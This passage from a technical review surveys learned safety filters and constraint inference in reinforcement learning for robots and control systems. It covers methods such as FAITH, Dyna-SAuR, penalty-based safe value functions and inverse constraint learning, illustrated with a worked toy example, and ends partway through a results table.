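The abstract also reports an 83% reduction in cost-gradient error, the error in the slope of the estimated cost. This figure comes from CarGoal2, where the error fell from 0.58 with the plain critic to 0.10. The conservative critic had an error of 1.95, which supports the criticism that overestimating risk distorts the slope. This matters for a policy that learns from the critic, because it depends on the slope. However, the conservative critic was the most accurate of the three at separating safe from unsafe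 areas, which is what a filter with a threshold depends on.

These results also weaken the case for the 2020 method, because the conservative critic had a higher average cost than the plain one in four of the six tasks. They do not directly contradict the 2020 results, since the differences were often small relative to the variation between runs and the test used the critic inside a different training algorithm. But they provide no evidence that a general overestimate reliably makes an agent safer.

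### Filters that take their constraint from a sentence

A critic normally has one fixed failure set. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained critics that also take a written constraint as input, such as an instruction to avoid the milk box. The filters are latent because they work on a neural network's internal representation of the camera images and the text, not on measured positions.

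The critic estimates the worst discounted future violation if a learned safety policy takes over after the current action. The constraint is therefore defined relative to this fallback policy, not the controller that performs the task. Higher values are safer, and the filter permits an action if its value is above a small margin.

When the nominal action does not pass, the filter tests 100 slightly altered copies of it. In one task, it also tests 100 actions from the safety policy. It then applies the passing candidate closest to the nominal action, or the safety policy's average action if none passes. In the experiments, this worked better overall than applying the first action drawn from the safety policy.

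This is a sampled version of the nearest-action filter, so errors in the critical set matter most. Testing more candidates helps to find a smaller correction, but it also makes the critic more likely to permit an unsafe action. If all 100 candidates are unsafe and each independently has a 1% chance of passing, at least one passes 63% of the time. The true figure would usually be lower, because a critic's errors at neighbouring actions tend to occur together.

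Tabbara and colleagues tested the filters in 50 simulated scenes per task. In two tasks, a robot arm had to place a block or wipe a table without touching the objects named in the constraint:

| Task | Information for the filter | Episodes with a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block | no filter | 76% | 100% |
| Placing a block | exact positions | 46% | 60% |
| Placing a block | images and text | 46% | 40% |
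| Wiping | no filter | 84% | 62% |
| Wiping | exact positions | 48% | 9% |
| Wiping | images and text | 72% | 6% |

For wiping, success is the average share of the dirt that the robot removed. The filter reduced collisions in every case, but they remained common and task success fell sharply. Camera images were only part of the problem, since collisions were also frequent when the filter knew the exact positions. Sharing one critic between constraints also contributed, since separate filters for each object reduced collisions in the wiping task to 18% when positions were exact.

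The filter did respond to the constraint's wording. When Tabbara and colleagues steered the arm towards an object in the block-placing scenes, it touched the object named in the constraint in 26% of runs and an unnamed object in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training data, collisions with the named object rose to 52%. They state that the filter cannot guarantee compliance with a written constraint.

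A third task, stacking blocks in a given order, gave better results. The nominal controller always reached for the wrong block first, and with images and text the filter achieved the right order in 80% of runs with three blocks. The "failure set" here contained every state in which the gripper was not above the right block, including the starting state, so the critic was learning to reach a target rather than avoid an irreversible failure.

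For all three tasks, the simulator supplied the labels that marked which states were failures during the critic's training. Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, could replace the simulator as the source of these labels. The most accurate of eleven models correctly labelled 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures, so a critic trained on its labels would learn that many failures are safe.

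## Learning the constraint while the nominal policy is being trained

In reinforcement learning, the nominal policy π changes with every update, and the critical set changes with it. A constraint that was accurate enough for one policy can therefore allow the next to fail. Massiani and colleagues proved their 2021 result for a given nominal policy, which leaves this problem open.

Later work deals with this problem by using a constraint that fits every policy, concentrating accuracy in the states the next policies are likely to visit, or building safety into the policy's own value function. The calculations for the example s' = 2s + a are again unpublished.

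### How far one update moves the critical set

At s = 0.4, the enlarged set that was admissible for π(s) = 0 permits the viable actions, from −0.5 to −0.3, and also the actions from 0.31 to 0.5. With a nominal action of 0, the filter returns −0.3 and the system stays safe. If one training step raises the nominal action to 0.01, it is 0.31 away from −0.3 but only 0.30 away from 0.31, so the filter returns 0.31, and the filtered action has changed by 0.61. The next state is 1.11, which is a failure.

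When an unviable nominal action moves outwards, the far end of the critical range moves twice as far, because the distance to the best viable action grows by the same amount. Small changes to a cautious policy can therefore make many new pairs critical. If training relaxes π(s) = −0.9s to π(s) = −0.8s, no nominal action inside the kernel changes by more than 0.05, but the area of the critical set rises from about 0.005 to 0.017. Almost three quarters of the pairs critical for the new policy were not critical for the old one.

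Training often pushes a policy in this direction, because many tasks reward speed or have goals close to the system's limits. A greedy learner usually has little data on the pairs that have just become critical, since the old policy rarely visited them.

### Training inside a perfect filter

A constraint equal to the viable set Q_V avoids the problem, because it contains no critical pairs for any policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, proves that, in the long run, a perfect filter does not prevent the policy from learning its task well.

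The proof compares two decision problems. In the first, which Oh and colleagues call a safety-critical Markov decision process, the policy must maximise its discounted reward while avoiding failure with probability 1. This is stricter than the usual constrained problem in reinforcement learning, which limits failures only on average and so allows rare ones. If the dynamics are random, an action is safe only if every possible next state lies in the viability kernel.

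The second problem has no safety constraint, but its environment includes a filter. When the policy proposes an action, the environment applies the filtered action and returns the resulting reward and next state. The filter is perfect if it meets two conditions at every state in the kernel:

- it always returns a safe action;
- it returns the proposed action unchanged if that action is safe.

The nearest-action filter on Q_V is perfect, and so is a filter on Q_V that replaces every unsafe proposal with a safe fallback action. The theorem doesn't depend on how the filter chooses its replacement.

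Oh and colleagues assume that every episode starts in the kernel, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, the rewards and the filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, they prove that the system stays safe throughout training, whatever the policy proposes. They also prove that any algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind converges on the filtered one, as long as its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, hold there. Finally, they prove that if a policy comes within ε of the best possible return in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best safe policy's return in the original problem.

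The last result follows from the filter's two conditions. At s = 0.4, the filter turns proposals from −0.5 to 0.5 into exactly the actions from −0.5 to −0.3, which are all the viable ones, so choosing the best proposal is the same as choosing the best viable action. The Bellman update for the optimal value, which takes the best sum of immediate reward and discounted future value, is therefore identical in the two problems. With a discount factor below 1, repeating this update converges to a single function, so both problems have the same optimal value.

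The same argument applies to a fixed filter built on a smaller control constraint, but it guarantees only the best policy within that constraint. Suppose the reward in the example is s. The system can stay at 0.5 with Q_V but only at 0.47 with a margin of 0.03, which lowers the long-run reward per step by 6%.

### What a learned filter lacks

A perfect filter requires knowing all of Q_V, which is the most demanding accuracy requirement. A learned filter will permit some unviable actions, so training is no longer guaranteed to be safe. It will also forbid some viable actions, which can rule out the best policy. If the designer keeps updating the filter while the policy trains, the filtered environment also changes, and the convergence result no longer applies.

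Oh and colleagues tested learned filters on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In the first, a two-wheeled car had to reach a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the second, it had to drive quickly along a circle without crossing a wall. Each observation contained 72 numbers in the first task and 40 in the second, far too many for a grid method.

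Both filters used the same learned fallback policy. One judged each proposed action by the policy's learned safety value. The other simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car safely came almost to a stop. A stationary car stays safe, so an accepted action always leaves a safe way to continue.

Over five training runs per task, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than constrained policy optimization or a standard algorithm that ended the episode after a violation. Both filtered policies earned at least as much reward as these alternatives. On the circle task, the simulation-based filter led to clearly higher rewards and faster learning, probably because it kept the car from spending time on unsafe attempts.

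These results show that filtering need not hurt performance, but they don't test the theorem's claim of optimality, because nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks. The simulation-based filter is not perfect in the theorem's sense, since it rejects viable actions from which the fallback policy cannot stop the car in time. The violation counts cover only the 100,000 to 150,000 steps spent training the task policy, not the 2 million simulator steps spent training the fallback policy.

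### A filter that learns ahead of the policy

A learned filter cannot be accurate everywhere, so Dyna-SAuR, the method of Eisele and colleagues, trains its filter on data suited to the policies that will use it. The method alternates between training the filter and training a task policy.

The method starts by training seven neural networks on recorded data to predict the next state. The model is uncertain where the networks disagree. The filter then learns entirely in simulated runs of this model, and leaving the region where the model is certain counts as a failure. The trained filter stays fixed while a new task policy trains in both the model and the real environment. The new data enlarge the region where the model is certain, so the next filter can be less restrictive.

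At each state, the filter outputs a half-space of permitted actions, which means all actions on one side of a flat boundary. With every component of the action scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the permitted actions satisfy w·a ≥ b. The filter network produces a vector u with length between 0 and 1, from which the method computes

w = u/|u| and b = (2|u| − 1)·(|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

The direction of u determines which side of the boundary the constraint permits, and the length of u determines how much of the action range it forbids. The constraint permits almost every action when the length is near 0 and almost none when it is near 1. An earlier method learned w and b directly, but many different values of w and b describe the same boundary, and some describe boundaries that don't cross the action range.

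In the example, u = −2s describes the exact viable set at every state strictly inside the kernel except s = 0, where no action needs to be forbidden. At s = 0.4, u is −0.8, which permits scaled actions up to −0.6, or −0.3 in the original units.

A half-space also prevents the sudden jump from −0.3 to 0.31, because the permitted actions have no gap between them. If a policy update moves the nominal action by 0.01, the filtered action at that state moves by at most 0.01. However, a half-space cannot permit both swerving left and swerving right while forbidding the actions in between. Eisele and colleagues justify this form for systems whose dynamics are linear in the action and leave other systems to future work.

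During training, the filter receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the simulated system stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low, and −100 when either condition fails. Another term penalises the length of u. Without this penalty, a filter that forbade nearly everything could score as well as one that forbade only what was necessary.

### Where the training data come from

Because the filter has to work with a policy that does not exist yet, Eisele and colleagues train it half on simulated runs with noisy proposals from the previous task policy and half on runs with pure noise.

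They also choose the starting states of these runs:

| Source of starting states | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary starting states | 5% | 10% |
| Earlier runs that failed | 30% | 45% |
| Earlier runs with high task reward | 65% | 45% |

From the failed runs, the method takes states 10 to 50 steps before the failure for CartPole and 20 to 100 steps before it for Walker. The last few states are of little use because no filter could have prevented the failure by then. The high-reward runs show where a good policy is likely to operate, which is where unnecessary prohibitions would do the most harm.

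In CartPole, a cart balances a pole, and its goal is at position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8. Walker, a two-legged robot with 17 state variables and six actions, must keep its height and body angle within limits. Eisele and colleagues ran each method ten times per task. Dyna-SAuR failed at least 100 times less often during training than every alternative, and at most once in any CartPole run. It earned more reward than the other safe methods on CartPole and about as much as the better of them on Walker. A similar method without a safety mechanism earned more reward on both tasks.

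The failure counts leave out the initial data, which Eisele and colleagues collected without safety constraints. CartPole needed 30,000 steps. Walker needed 4 million because the model has to be accurate over whole half-spaces of a six-dimensional action space. The comparison is fair because the alternatives received the same number of steps before the count began, but an engineer with a real walking robot would still need a way to obtain those 4 million steps.

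When Eisele and colleagues replaced the chosen starting states with ordinary ones, failures increased and rewards fell on both tasks, though rewards fell only slightly on CartPole. This supports concentrating data in states that matter. They did not test the mixture of proposed actions separately, so it is unclear how much including the previous policy helps. The description of the half-space mattered most, as the method could not learn a reliable filter when it learned w and b directly.

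### FAITH: keeping the old failures

A filter trained only on the current policy's data can forget dangers that the policy no longer encounters. If the policy later takes more risks, the filter has to relearn them. *FAITH*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues, describes a method that aims to avoid this by keeping a large store of past transitions, including unsafe ones and ones close to the boundary.

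FAITH trains four networks at the same time:

- The safety critic Q(s, a) estimates the worst future violation if the system takes action a and then does its best to stay safe. A positive value means that a violation is unavoidable.
- The fallback actor learns to choose the action with the lowest critic value. The critic's training needs this action at the next state.
- The filter receives the state and the nominal action and outputs a correction.
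- The task policy learns from the task reward alone, with the filter in place.

The first three learn from the stored data, while the task policy learns only from fresh runs. The fallback actor also controls the system in some runs, which are added to the stored data but not used to train the task policy. The critic learns from these runs what happens after actions that the task policy would not take.

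The filter network replaces the search for the nearest permitted action. Its training minimises

|a − π(s)|² + λ·max(0, Q(s, a) + δ),

where a is the filtered action, δ is a safety margin and λ sets the weight of safety. The nominal actions in this training are a mixture of stored and random ones, so the filter doesn't depend entirely on the current policy.

The weight λ must be larger when the nominal action needs a larger correction. Suppose the critic in the example is |2s + a| − 0.5 and δ is 0. At s = 0.4, a nominal action of 0 needs a correction of 0.3, and the formula gives the correct action, −0.3, only if λ is at least 0.6. With λ = 0.4, it gives −0.2, which is unviable. A nominal action of 0.5 needs a correction of 0.8 and a λ of at least 1.6. A weight that was large enough early in training can therefore be too small later if the policy's actions come to need larger corrections,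 which is a reason to raise λ during training, as FAITH does.

If no action is safe, the same formula still gives an action, which approaches the one with the smallest predicted violation as λ grows. The predicted violation of an exact minimiser is at most D²/λ above the smallest, where D is the largest distance between two actions.

### What the FAITH tests found

Zhang and colleagues first tested FAITH on a double integrator that had to keep its position within 1 of the centre. The reward was highest at a distance of 2, so the task policy had a constant incentive to leave the safe region. Starting from states where safety was possible, FAITH never failed, and its return of −220.6 was close to the best possible safe return of −219.4. It also never failed on a version of the Safety Gymnasium circle task, where every competing method had some failures.

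They then changed one part of the method at a time, with three training runs for each version:

| Version | Double integrator: safe runs | Return | Circle task: safe runs | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAITH | 100% | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 |
| New task policy trained with the finished filter | 99.98% | −221.1 | 100% | 18.5 |
| Task policy trained without the filter's effects | 97.5% | −230.5 | 98.4% | 9.0 |
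| No runs by the fallback actor | 83.9% | −221.6 | 97.7% | 18.2 |
| A quarter of the final λ | 0.01% | −208.2 | 95.3% | 19.0 |

The second row is the most direct evidence on the moving critical set. In tests after training, a filter that had learned alongside one policy also kept a new policy safe, or very nearly so. However, both policies pursued the same reward, so they probably proposed similar actions, and a new task would be a harder test.

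In the third row, the policy does not adapt to the filter, and both rewards and safety fall. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a policy proposes more unsafe actions, which then fill the stored data and make a good filter harder to learn. They did not run a version that discards old data, so the value of keeping it is plausible but untested.

In a larger test, a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area. FAITH kept 99.95% of 4,096 runs safe, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and retained 97% of the unfiltered reward. When the robot also received a push at the start, FAITH kept 85.5% of runs safe, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% for the best competing filter. The difference between the two filters is small enough to be chance. The robot learned to respond to a strong push by falling away from the protected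 area, which lowered its reward because it gave up its balance.

FAITH's theoretical guarantee comes from Oh and colleagues' theorem, so it requires a perfect filter. Zhang and colleagues state that the learned filter has no formal guarantee because of learning errors, the finite λ and discounting in the critic's training.

### Putting safety into the value function

If a single value function represents both the task and safety, there is no separate constraint to become outdated as the policy changes. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty for failure from the reward, as Massiani and colleagues do in *Safe Value Functions*.

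A large enough penalty p works because a safe policy can always avoid it from a viable state, but no policy can avoid it forever from an unviable one. The return of the best safe policy from a viable state therefore doesn't depend on p. If failure follows within at most T steps from an unviable state, the value of that state is at most G − γᵀp, where G is the most reward the system could collect before failing. This value falls without limit as p grows, so at some point leaving the kernel becomes worse than staying.

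Massiani and colleagues show that this is certain to happen once

p > (G + D/γ − V_min)/γᵀ.

Here V_min is the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy, and D is the largest amount by which the immediate reward of an unviable pair can exceed that of a viable one.

The factor γᵀ can make the required penalty very large. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.6, the formula gives a sufficient penalty of about 52 for T = 5 and about 690 for T = 10. With γ = 0.99 and T = 10, about 13 is enough, because the agent discounts a failure ten steps away less.

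The proof requires a limit T on how long the system can survive outside the kernel, and the example s' = 2s + a has none. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each step on which |s| exceeds 0.5. It can collect this reward for as many steps as it likes by moving to a state outside the kernel but close enough to the edge. The penalty then comes so late that discounting makes it negligible, and no finite p prevents this. Massiani and colleagues note that smooth models often predict such long survival, but that people don't observe it in real machines.

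### The satellite that needed a penalty of 111

The size of the penalty also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that could fire a thruster towards or away from the planet. The satellite failed if its distance from the planet fell to 1 or rose to 15. Its task was to stay at a distance of 10, and the discount factor was 0.6.

With a reward of 1 only for resting at the target, any positive penalty was enough, because no satellite that was bound to fail could earn the reward. When the reward was instead given for any distance between 9 and 11, whatever the speed, a satellite could earn it while moving past the target towards an unavoidable failure. With a penalty of 1, some states where failure was unavoidable then had a higher value than some viable ones. The penalty had to be 111 to make the value function safe everywhere.

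A third reward penalised high speed and thruster use. It lowered the value of some viable states, and the required penalty rose to 136.

A designer can also use such a value function as a constraint by treating states above some threshold value as viable. For the third reward, this threshold had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53, so a network would have to be accurate to within about 0.01 near the boundary. Combining safety and task in one function therefore does not remove the need for accuracy. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimated value needs less accuracy, because it only needs the estimate for some viable action to be higher than the estimates for all the unviable ones at each state it visits.

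Penalties are also unsuitable if the designer wants to allow a small risk of failure. In a two-action example by Massiani and colleagues, the best policy within the permitted risk takes the dangerous action 10% of the time. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes this policy optimal, but with that penalty, taking the dangerous action at any other frequency, including 100%, is equally good.

The theory applies to exact value functions. Massiani and colleagues call it an important open question whether a finite penalty is also enough when a neural network represents the value. A penalty doesn't protect the system during training, so safe training still requires a filter, which creates a different problem for learning.

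### When many proposals lead to the same action

At s = 0.4 in the example, the filter on Q_V replaces every proposal above −0.3 with −0.3, so the proposals −0.2 and 0.5 lead to the same next state and reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. When actions have several components, it affects all unsafe proposals that lie in the same perpendicular direction from a point on the boundary of the permitted set.

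Aliasing can stop a policy from improving. Suppose the best viable action for the task at s = 0.4 is −0.4, and the policy currently proposes −0.2. The filter replaces every proposal above −0.3 with −0.3, so these proposals all have the same true action-value. Many algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its estimated action-value. Here the true slope at −0.2 is zero, so the policy keeps proposing −0.2 and the filter keeps returning −0.3.

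Markgraf and colleagues compare training with the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, and training with it as the last layer of the policy, so that the training algorithm differentiates through it. Both approaches have the same optimal value, and for one class of algorithms with random policies they produce identical updates. For deterministic policies, aliasing affects them differently. When the filter is in the environment, the flat region appears in the learned action-value, but an imperfect estimate is rarely exactly flat and may still point in a useful direction. If the filter is instead part of the policy, its derivative is exactly zero in the perpendicular direction, regardless of how good the estimate is.

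The experimental results are consistent with this analysis. Markgraf and colleagues trained deterministic policies to balance a pendulum, balance a quadrotor, steer around obstacles and manage a building's energy use. The two versions did about equally well on the pendulum. On the other three tasks, placing the filter in the environment gave clearly better results, because several runs with the filter in the policy did not converge.

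The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each correction, such as w|a − π(s)|², where a is the filtered action. This restores a slope in the flat region. In the example, the penalty moves the proposal from −0.2 back towards −0.3, where the task reward can then move it to −0.4. With a perfect filter and a deterministic policy, the penalty does not lower the best achievable return, because the policy can propose the filtered action itself and incur no penalty. A policy that adds random noise to its actions is still penalized near the boundary, which can make it too cautious.

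For deterministic policies with the filter in the last layer, remedies of this kind improved the results on all four tasks. The better of two such remedies matched or beat putting the filter in the environment with a correction penalty, but training took 3 to 12 times as long. For stochastic policies, the penalties helped on three tasks and slightly reduced performance on the obstacle task, where the best route runs close to the unsafe region.

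Aliasing also affects how accurate the constraint has to be. Without a penalty, the policy's reward is no lower when it proposes actions far beyond the boundary, so its proposals can drift outwards during training and enlarge the critical set. A penalty on corrections keeps the proposals close to the boundary. At s = 0.4, the critical actions range from just above −0.3 up to 0.3 if the nominal action is 0, but only up to −0.2 if it is −0.25. Eisele and colleagues subtract the size of each correction from the task reward, so their policy learns to propose actions that need little correction.

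## Inferring the constraint from safe demonstrations

Most of the methods above need a known failure set or several failures to learn from. Inverse constraint learning instead uses demonstrations that respect the constraint, such as recordings of a careful driver, and the reward the demonstrator was pursuing. When the demonstrator passed up reward, the learner looks for a constraint that explains why. The calculations for the example s' = 2s + a are again unpublished.

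### Alternating between a policy and a constraint

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik et al., 2020) illustrates the idea with two bridges. An agent earns reward for reaching a goal quickly, and the shorter route crosses the lower bridge. In the real world a lion sits on that bridge, so the expert takes the upper one. The simulator has no lion, so a policy trained there on the reward alone takes the lower bridge. By comparing the two routes, the learner can infer that the lower bridge is off limits, even if it never finds out why.

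Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, treat the problem as a game between a policy and a constraint. The constraint is a cost function c(s, a), and J(π, c) is the expected total cost of following π. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Train a policy to collect as much reward as possible while its cost under the current estimate of c stays at or below the demonstrator's.
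2. Choose the c that makes J(π, c) − J(π_E, c) largest, where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and the first term is averaged over all policies trained so far. A regularising term stops c from changing too abruptly.

In the bridge example, the first policy has no constraint and takes the lower bridge. The second step makes that bridge costly, so the next policy takes the upper one, as the expert does.

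Kim and colleagues prove that, for at least one of the estimates, a policy optimised under it earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator, and any excess violation of the true constraint shrinks towards zero with more rounds. This requires the true constraint to be among the candidates, but the estimate does not have to match it everywhere.

The policies in the first step may violate the real constraint, which is harmless only in a simulator. Offline methods avoid these trials but usually need recordings of unsafe behaviour. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) describes an offline method that needs only safe demonstrations. The method learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby trajectories with higher reward, and treats these as violations. In simulation,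 it led to safer behaviour than earlier offline methods.

### What the demonstrations settle

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Suppose three routes have rewards of 2, 1 and −3, and the demonstrator picks each with probability proportional to e^reward. The demonstrator then picks the second route 27% of the time. Forbidding the first route raises this to 98%, while forbidding the third leaves it at about 27%. A demonstration of the second route is therefore strong evidence that the first is forbidden, but almost no evidence about whether the third is.

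A trajectory usually has many states, so knowing that it breaks the constraint does not show which of them are unsafe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, narrow down the unsafe states by changing only part of a demonstrated trajectory. If changing a single state improves the trajectory on the demonstrator's objective, and the demonstrator was optimal, the new state must be unsafe.

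One experiment tested how much a learner gains from considering the shorter paths a demonstrator avoids, using a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped unsafe region. Four demonstrations of shortest safe paths left 256 possible unsafe sets when the learner used only the cells the demonstrator had visited. Adding the avoided paths reduced these to three. No further task could distinguish the three, because no shorter path went through just one of the two uncertain cells.

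Chou and colleagues also prove that when the state moves at most Δx per step, a learner can be certain a state is unsafe only if it lies within Δx of the unsafe set's edge. More demonstrations cannot determine whether states deeper inside the set are unsafe.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, sort state-action pairs into three groups. Pairs the expert uses are consistent with the constraint. Unused pairs that would have given more reward than the expert's choices violate it. They call the remaining pairs "non-critical" and don't forbid them, because they want the smallest constraint that explains the expert's behaviour.

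Other methods treat the undetermined pairs differently. In *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) learn a varied set of constraints that each explain the demonstrations, and let the user choose among them. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) balance caution against reward by using action-values that combine reward with an assessment of safety.

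The opposite error is to forbid everything the demonstrator did not do. Kim and colleagues explain that this happens when the learner's policy is random enough to visit every reachable state, because the second step then improves its objective by penalising every state missing from the demonstrations. They reduce the problem by combining tasks that share a constraint. In a simulated maze with ten tasks, a constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Training on all ten together roughly recovered the real walls, but averaging ten separately learned constraints did not.

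### Comparison with the critical set

The unused pairs that would have earned more reward resemble the critical set of Massiani, Heim and Trimpe. This comparison is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

Suppose the demonstrator is the filter on Q_V around π(s) = 0, and the reward for each step is −|a|². At s = 0.4, the demonstrator takes −0.3. Every action strictly between −0.3 and 0.3 would have earned more, so the learner can conclude they are all unviable. These are all the critical actions at that state except 0.3, which would have earned the same as −0.3. Forbidding 0.3 as well is the safe choice. The demonstration provides no information about actions below −0.3 or above 0.3, but Theorem 6 allows K to either permit or forbid them.

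These demonstrations therefore provide almost exactly the information needed for an admissible constraint at the states they cover. This depends on the demonstrator choosing each action by its immediate reward. A more far-sighted demonstrator might take −0.2 at s = 0.1 to bring the state to zero and avoid later corrections. A learner that assumes a nearest-action filter would then forbid every action strictly between −0.2 and 0.2, although all of them are viable. Yue and colleagues avoid this mistake by comparing total future rewards, but their second group then no longer matches the critical set.

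In *Inverse Safety Filtering*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) infer constraints directly from a filter's corrections. Their robots move furniture together, and some obstacles are known to only one robot. A teammate locates such an obstacle by comparing that robot's nominal action with its filtered action. If the obstacle's size and shape are known, one observation is enough, provided the filter changed the action and the robot can move in enough directions.

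A correction helps the learner locate the constraint's boundary. Suppose the learner knows that the constraint has the form |2s + a| ≤ b but does not know b. If the filter changes the action from 0 to −0.3 at s = 0.4, the learner can infer that b = 0.5. If the filter leaves the action at 0 when s = 0.1, the learner can infer only that b is at least 0.2.

Kim and colleagues also argue that identifying the constraint everywhere is too strong a goal when rewards lead the learner to visit only some states. Their condition for full identification requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. With fewer tasks, they can still guarantee approximate safety on average over new tasks from the same distribution. This guarantee is weaker than Theorem 6, which guarantees the right action at every state in the kernel, but it covers tasks the learner has not seen.

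### Why the result is not the failure set

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ideal learner recovers the backward reachable tube, not just the failure set, such as the positions of the trees that a driver avoids. The tube contains every state from which failure is inevitable, including the failures themselves. Without disturbances, it is everything outside the viability kernel. In the example, the failure set is |s| > 1 and the tube is |s| > 0.5.

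They argue that a demonstrator who never fails never enters the tube, because anyone who enters it fails sooner or later. Forbidding the whole tube therefore rules out no safe policy. The best policy is the same whether the demonstrator has to avoid the tube or only the failure set, so we cannot tell from demonstrations alone which constraint the demonstrator was following.

Qadri and colleagues then show which set the algorithm returns. They assume that the first policy, which has no constraint, is random enough to visit every state, and that the demonstrator visits every state outside the tube with some probability. The best classifier for separating their states gives each state the value

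ĉ(s) = log(ρ_learner(s)/ρ_demonstrator(s)),

where ρ is how often each policy visits s. This value is infinite inside the tube, where the demonstrator never goes, and finite everywhere else. One exact round is therefore enough to recover the tube.

The coverage assumption is essential because the formula marks every state the demonstrator never visits, whether or not failure is inevitable there. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that one task rarely provides full coverage and suggest combining several. The demonstrations also have to reflect failures at any later time. If a demonstrator has to survive only ten more steps, entering s = 0.5001 has no consequences, because the system can survive twelve from there.

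A filter on the same machine has to act before failure becomes unavoidable, so the tube is more useful to it than the failure set. But the whole tube is also the hardest set to learn, as in the test by Massiani and colleagues with a uniformly random nominal policy.

### Tests with an agile and a sluggish car

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to avoid a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car's state is its position and heading. Its base speed was 0.6, and disturbances could push it at up to 0.6 along each axis. An agile version could change its speed by up to 1.5 and turn at up to 1.5, while a sluggish version had a limit of 0.7 for both.

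When facing the obstacle, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbances can push it forward. The sluggish car can reverse at only 0.1, so a disturbance can push it into the obstacle.

For each version of the car, Qadri and colleagues trained the algorithm of Kim and colleagues for five epochs on about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. They computed the true tubes on a 200 × 200 × 200 grid. The sluggish car had a larger tube and a larger learned constraint. In plots, both learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes. The agile car's tube was close to the obstacle itself. Qadri and colleagues give this as one reason why earlier work on agile systems seemed to recover the failure set.

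The plots are the main evidence. The paper also reports classification scores over three training runs, but according to the caption, they use the failure set as the reference, so it is unclear how well they measure agreement with the tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations.

### Transfer to another machine

A learned tube depends on the demonstrator's dynamics, so it may not suit another machine, even if the failure set is the same. If the action limit in the example is m ≤ 1 instead of 0.5, the kernel is |s| ≤ m. Demonstrations with m = 0.25 give a constraint that keeps the original system safe but uses only half of its kernel. Demonstrations with m = 1 give |s| ≤ 1, which is the failure limit. A filter that checks only the next state against this constraint would let the original system move from 0.4 to 0.8, which is outside its kernel, and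 then fail.

Qadri and colleagues analyse such transfers mathematically and conclude that a constraint learned from a sluggish machine makes an agile one too cautious, while a constraint learned from a very agile machine works on a less agile one. The second conclusion holds for a policy optimised over its whole future, because such a policy avoids 0.8 to prevent the failure that follows, but not for a filter that checks only one step ahead.

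Under their assumptions, a moderately agile machine's tube lies inside a sluggish machine's tube. Any policy that keeps the sluggish machine out of its own tube therefore also satisfies a constraint transferred from the moderately agile one. Because the transferred constraint rules out no safe policy, their further claim that it makes the sluggish machine too cautious does not follow.

Anwar and colleagues report that their learned constraints transferred to agents with different bodies and rewards. This is compatible with the 2025 result if each agent could still avoid the forbidden region at the last moment, because their tubes would then be nearly the same.

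Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set itself by learning a constraint from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids. If the tubes are nested, this gives the most agile machine's tube, so the accuracy of the result depends on how close that tube is to the failure set.

### Training a barrier function from inferred labels

Neural control barrier functions usually need states labelled as safe or unsafe. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, obtain these labels from demonstrations. They also need the dynamics and a nominal controller that performs the task but may be unsafe. Their method, ICL-CBF, repeats four steps:

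1. Run the nominal controller from random starting states and label each state it visits with the current constraint estimate. A state is unsafe if its estimate is at least δ.
2. Train the barrier function to separate the two groups and to satisfy the barrier inequality on safe transitions.
3. Run the nominal controller again, with the barrier function as a filter.
4. Update the constraint estimate to distinguish the states in these filtered runs from those in the demonstrations.

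The filter replaces the constrained reinforcement learning in Kim and colleagues' algorithm. As a shortcut, Yang and Sibai train the barrier function only in the last round. In earlier rounds, they try a grid of actions, keep those whose next state the constraint estimate permits, and choose the one closest to the nominal action.

They compared ICL-CBF with two methods that don't use the nominal controller to find unsafe states. ROCBF labels states at the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe, and iDBF does so for states reached by actions the demonstrator was unlikely to take. A fourth barrier function, L-CBF, learned from the true labels. The table shows the share of runs with a collision, followed by the share that reached the goal:

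| System | ROCBF | ICL-CBF | L-CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with directly controlled velocity | 0%, 9.8% | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% |
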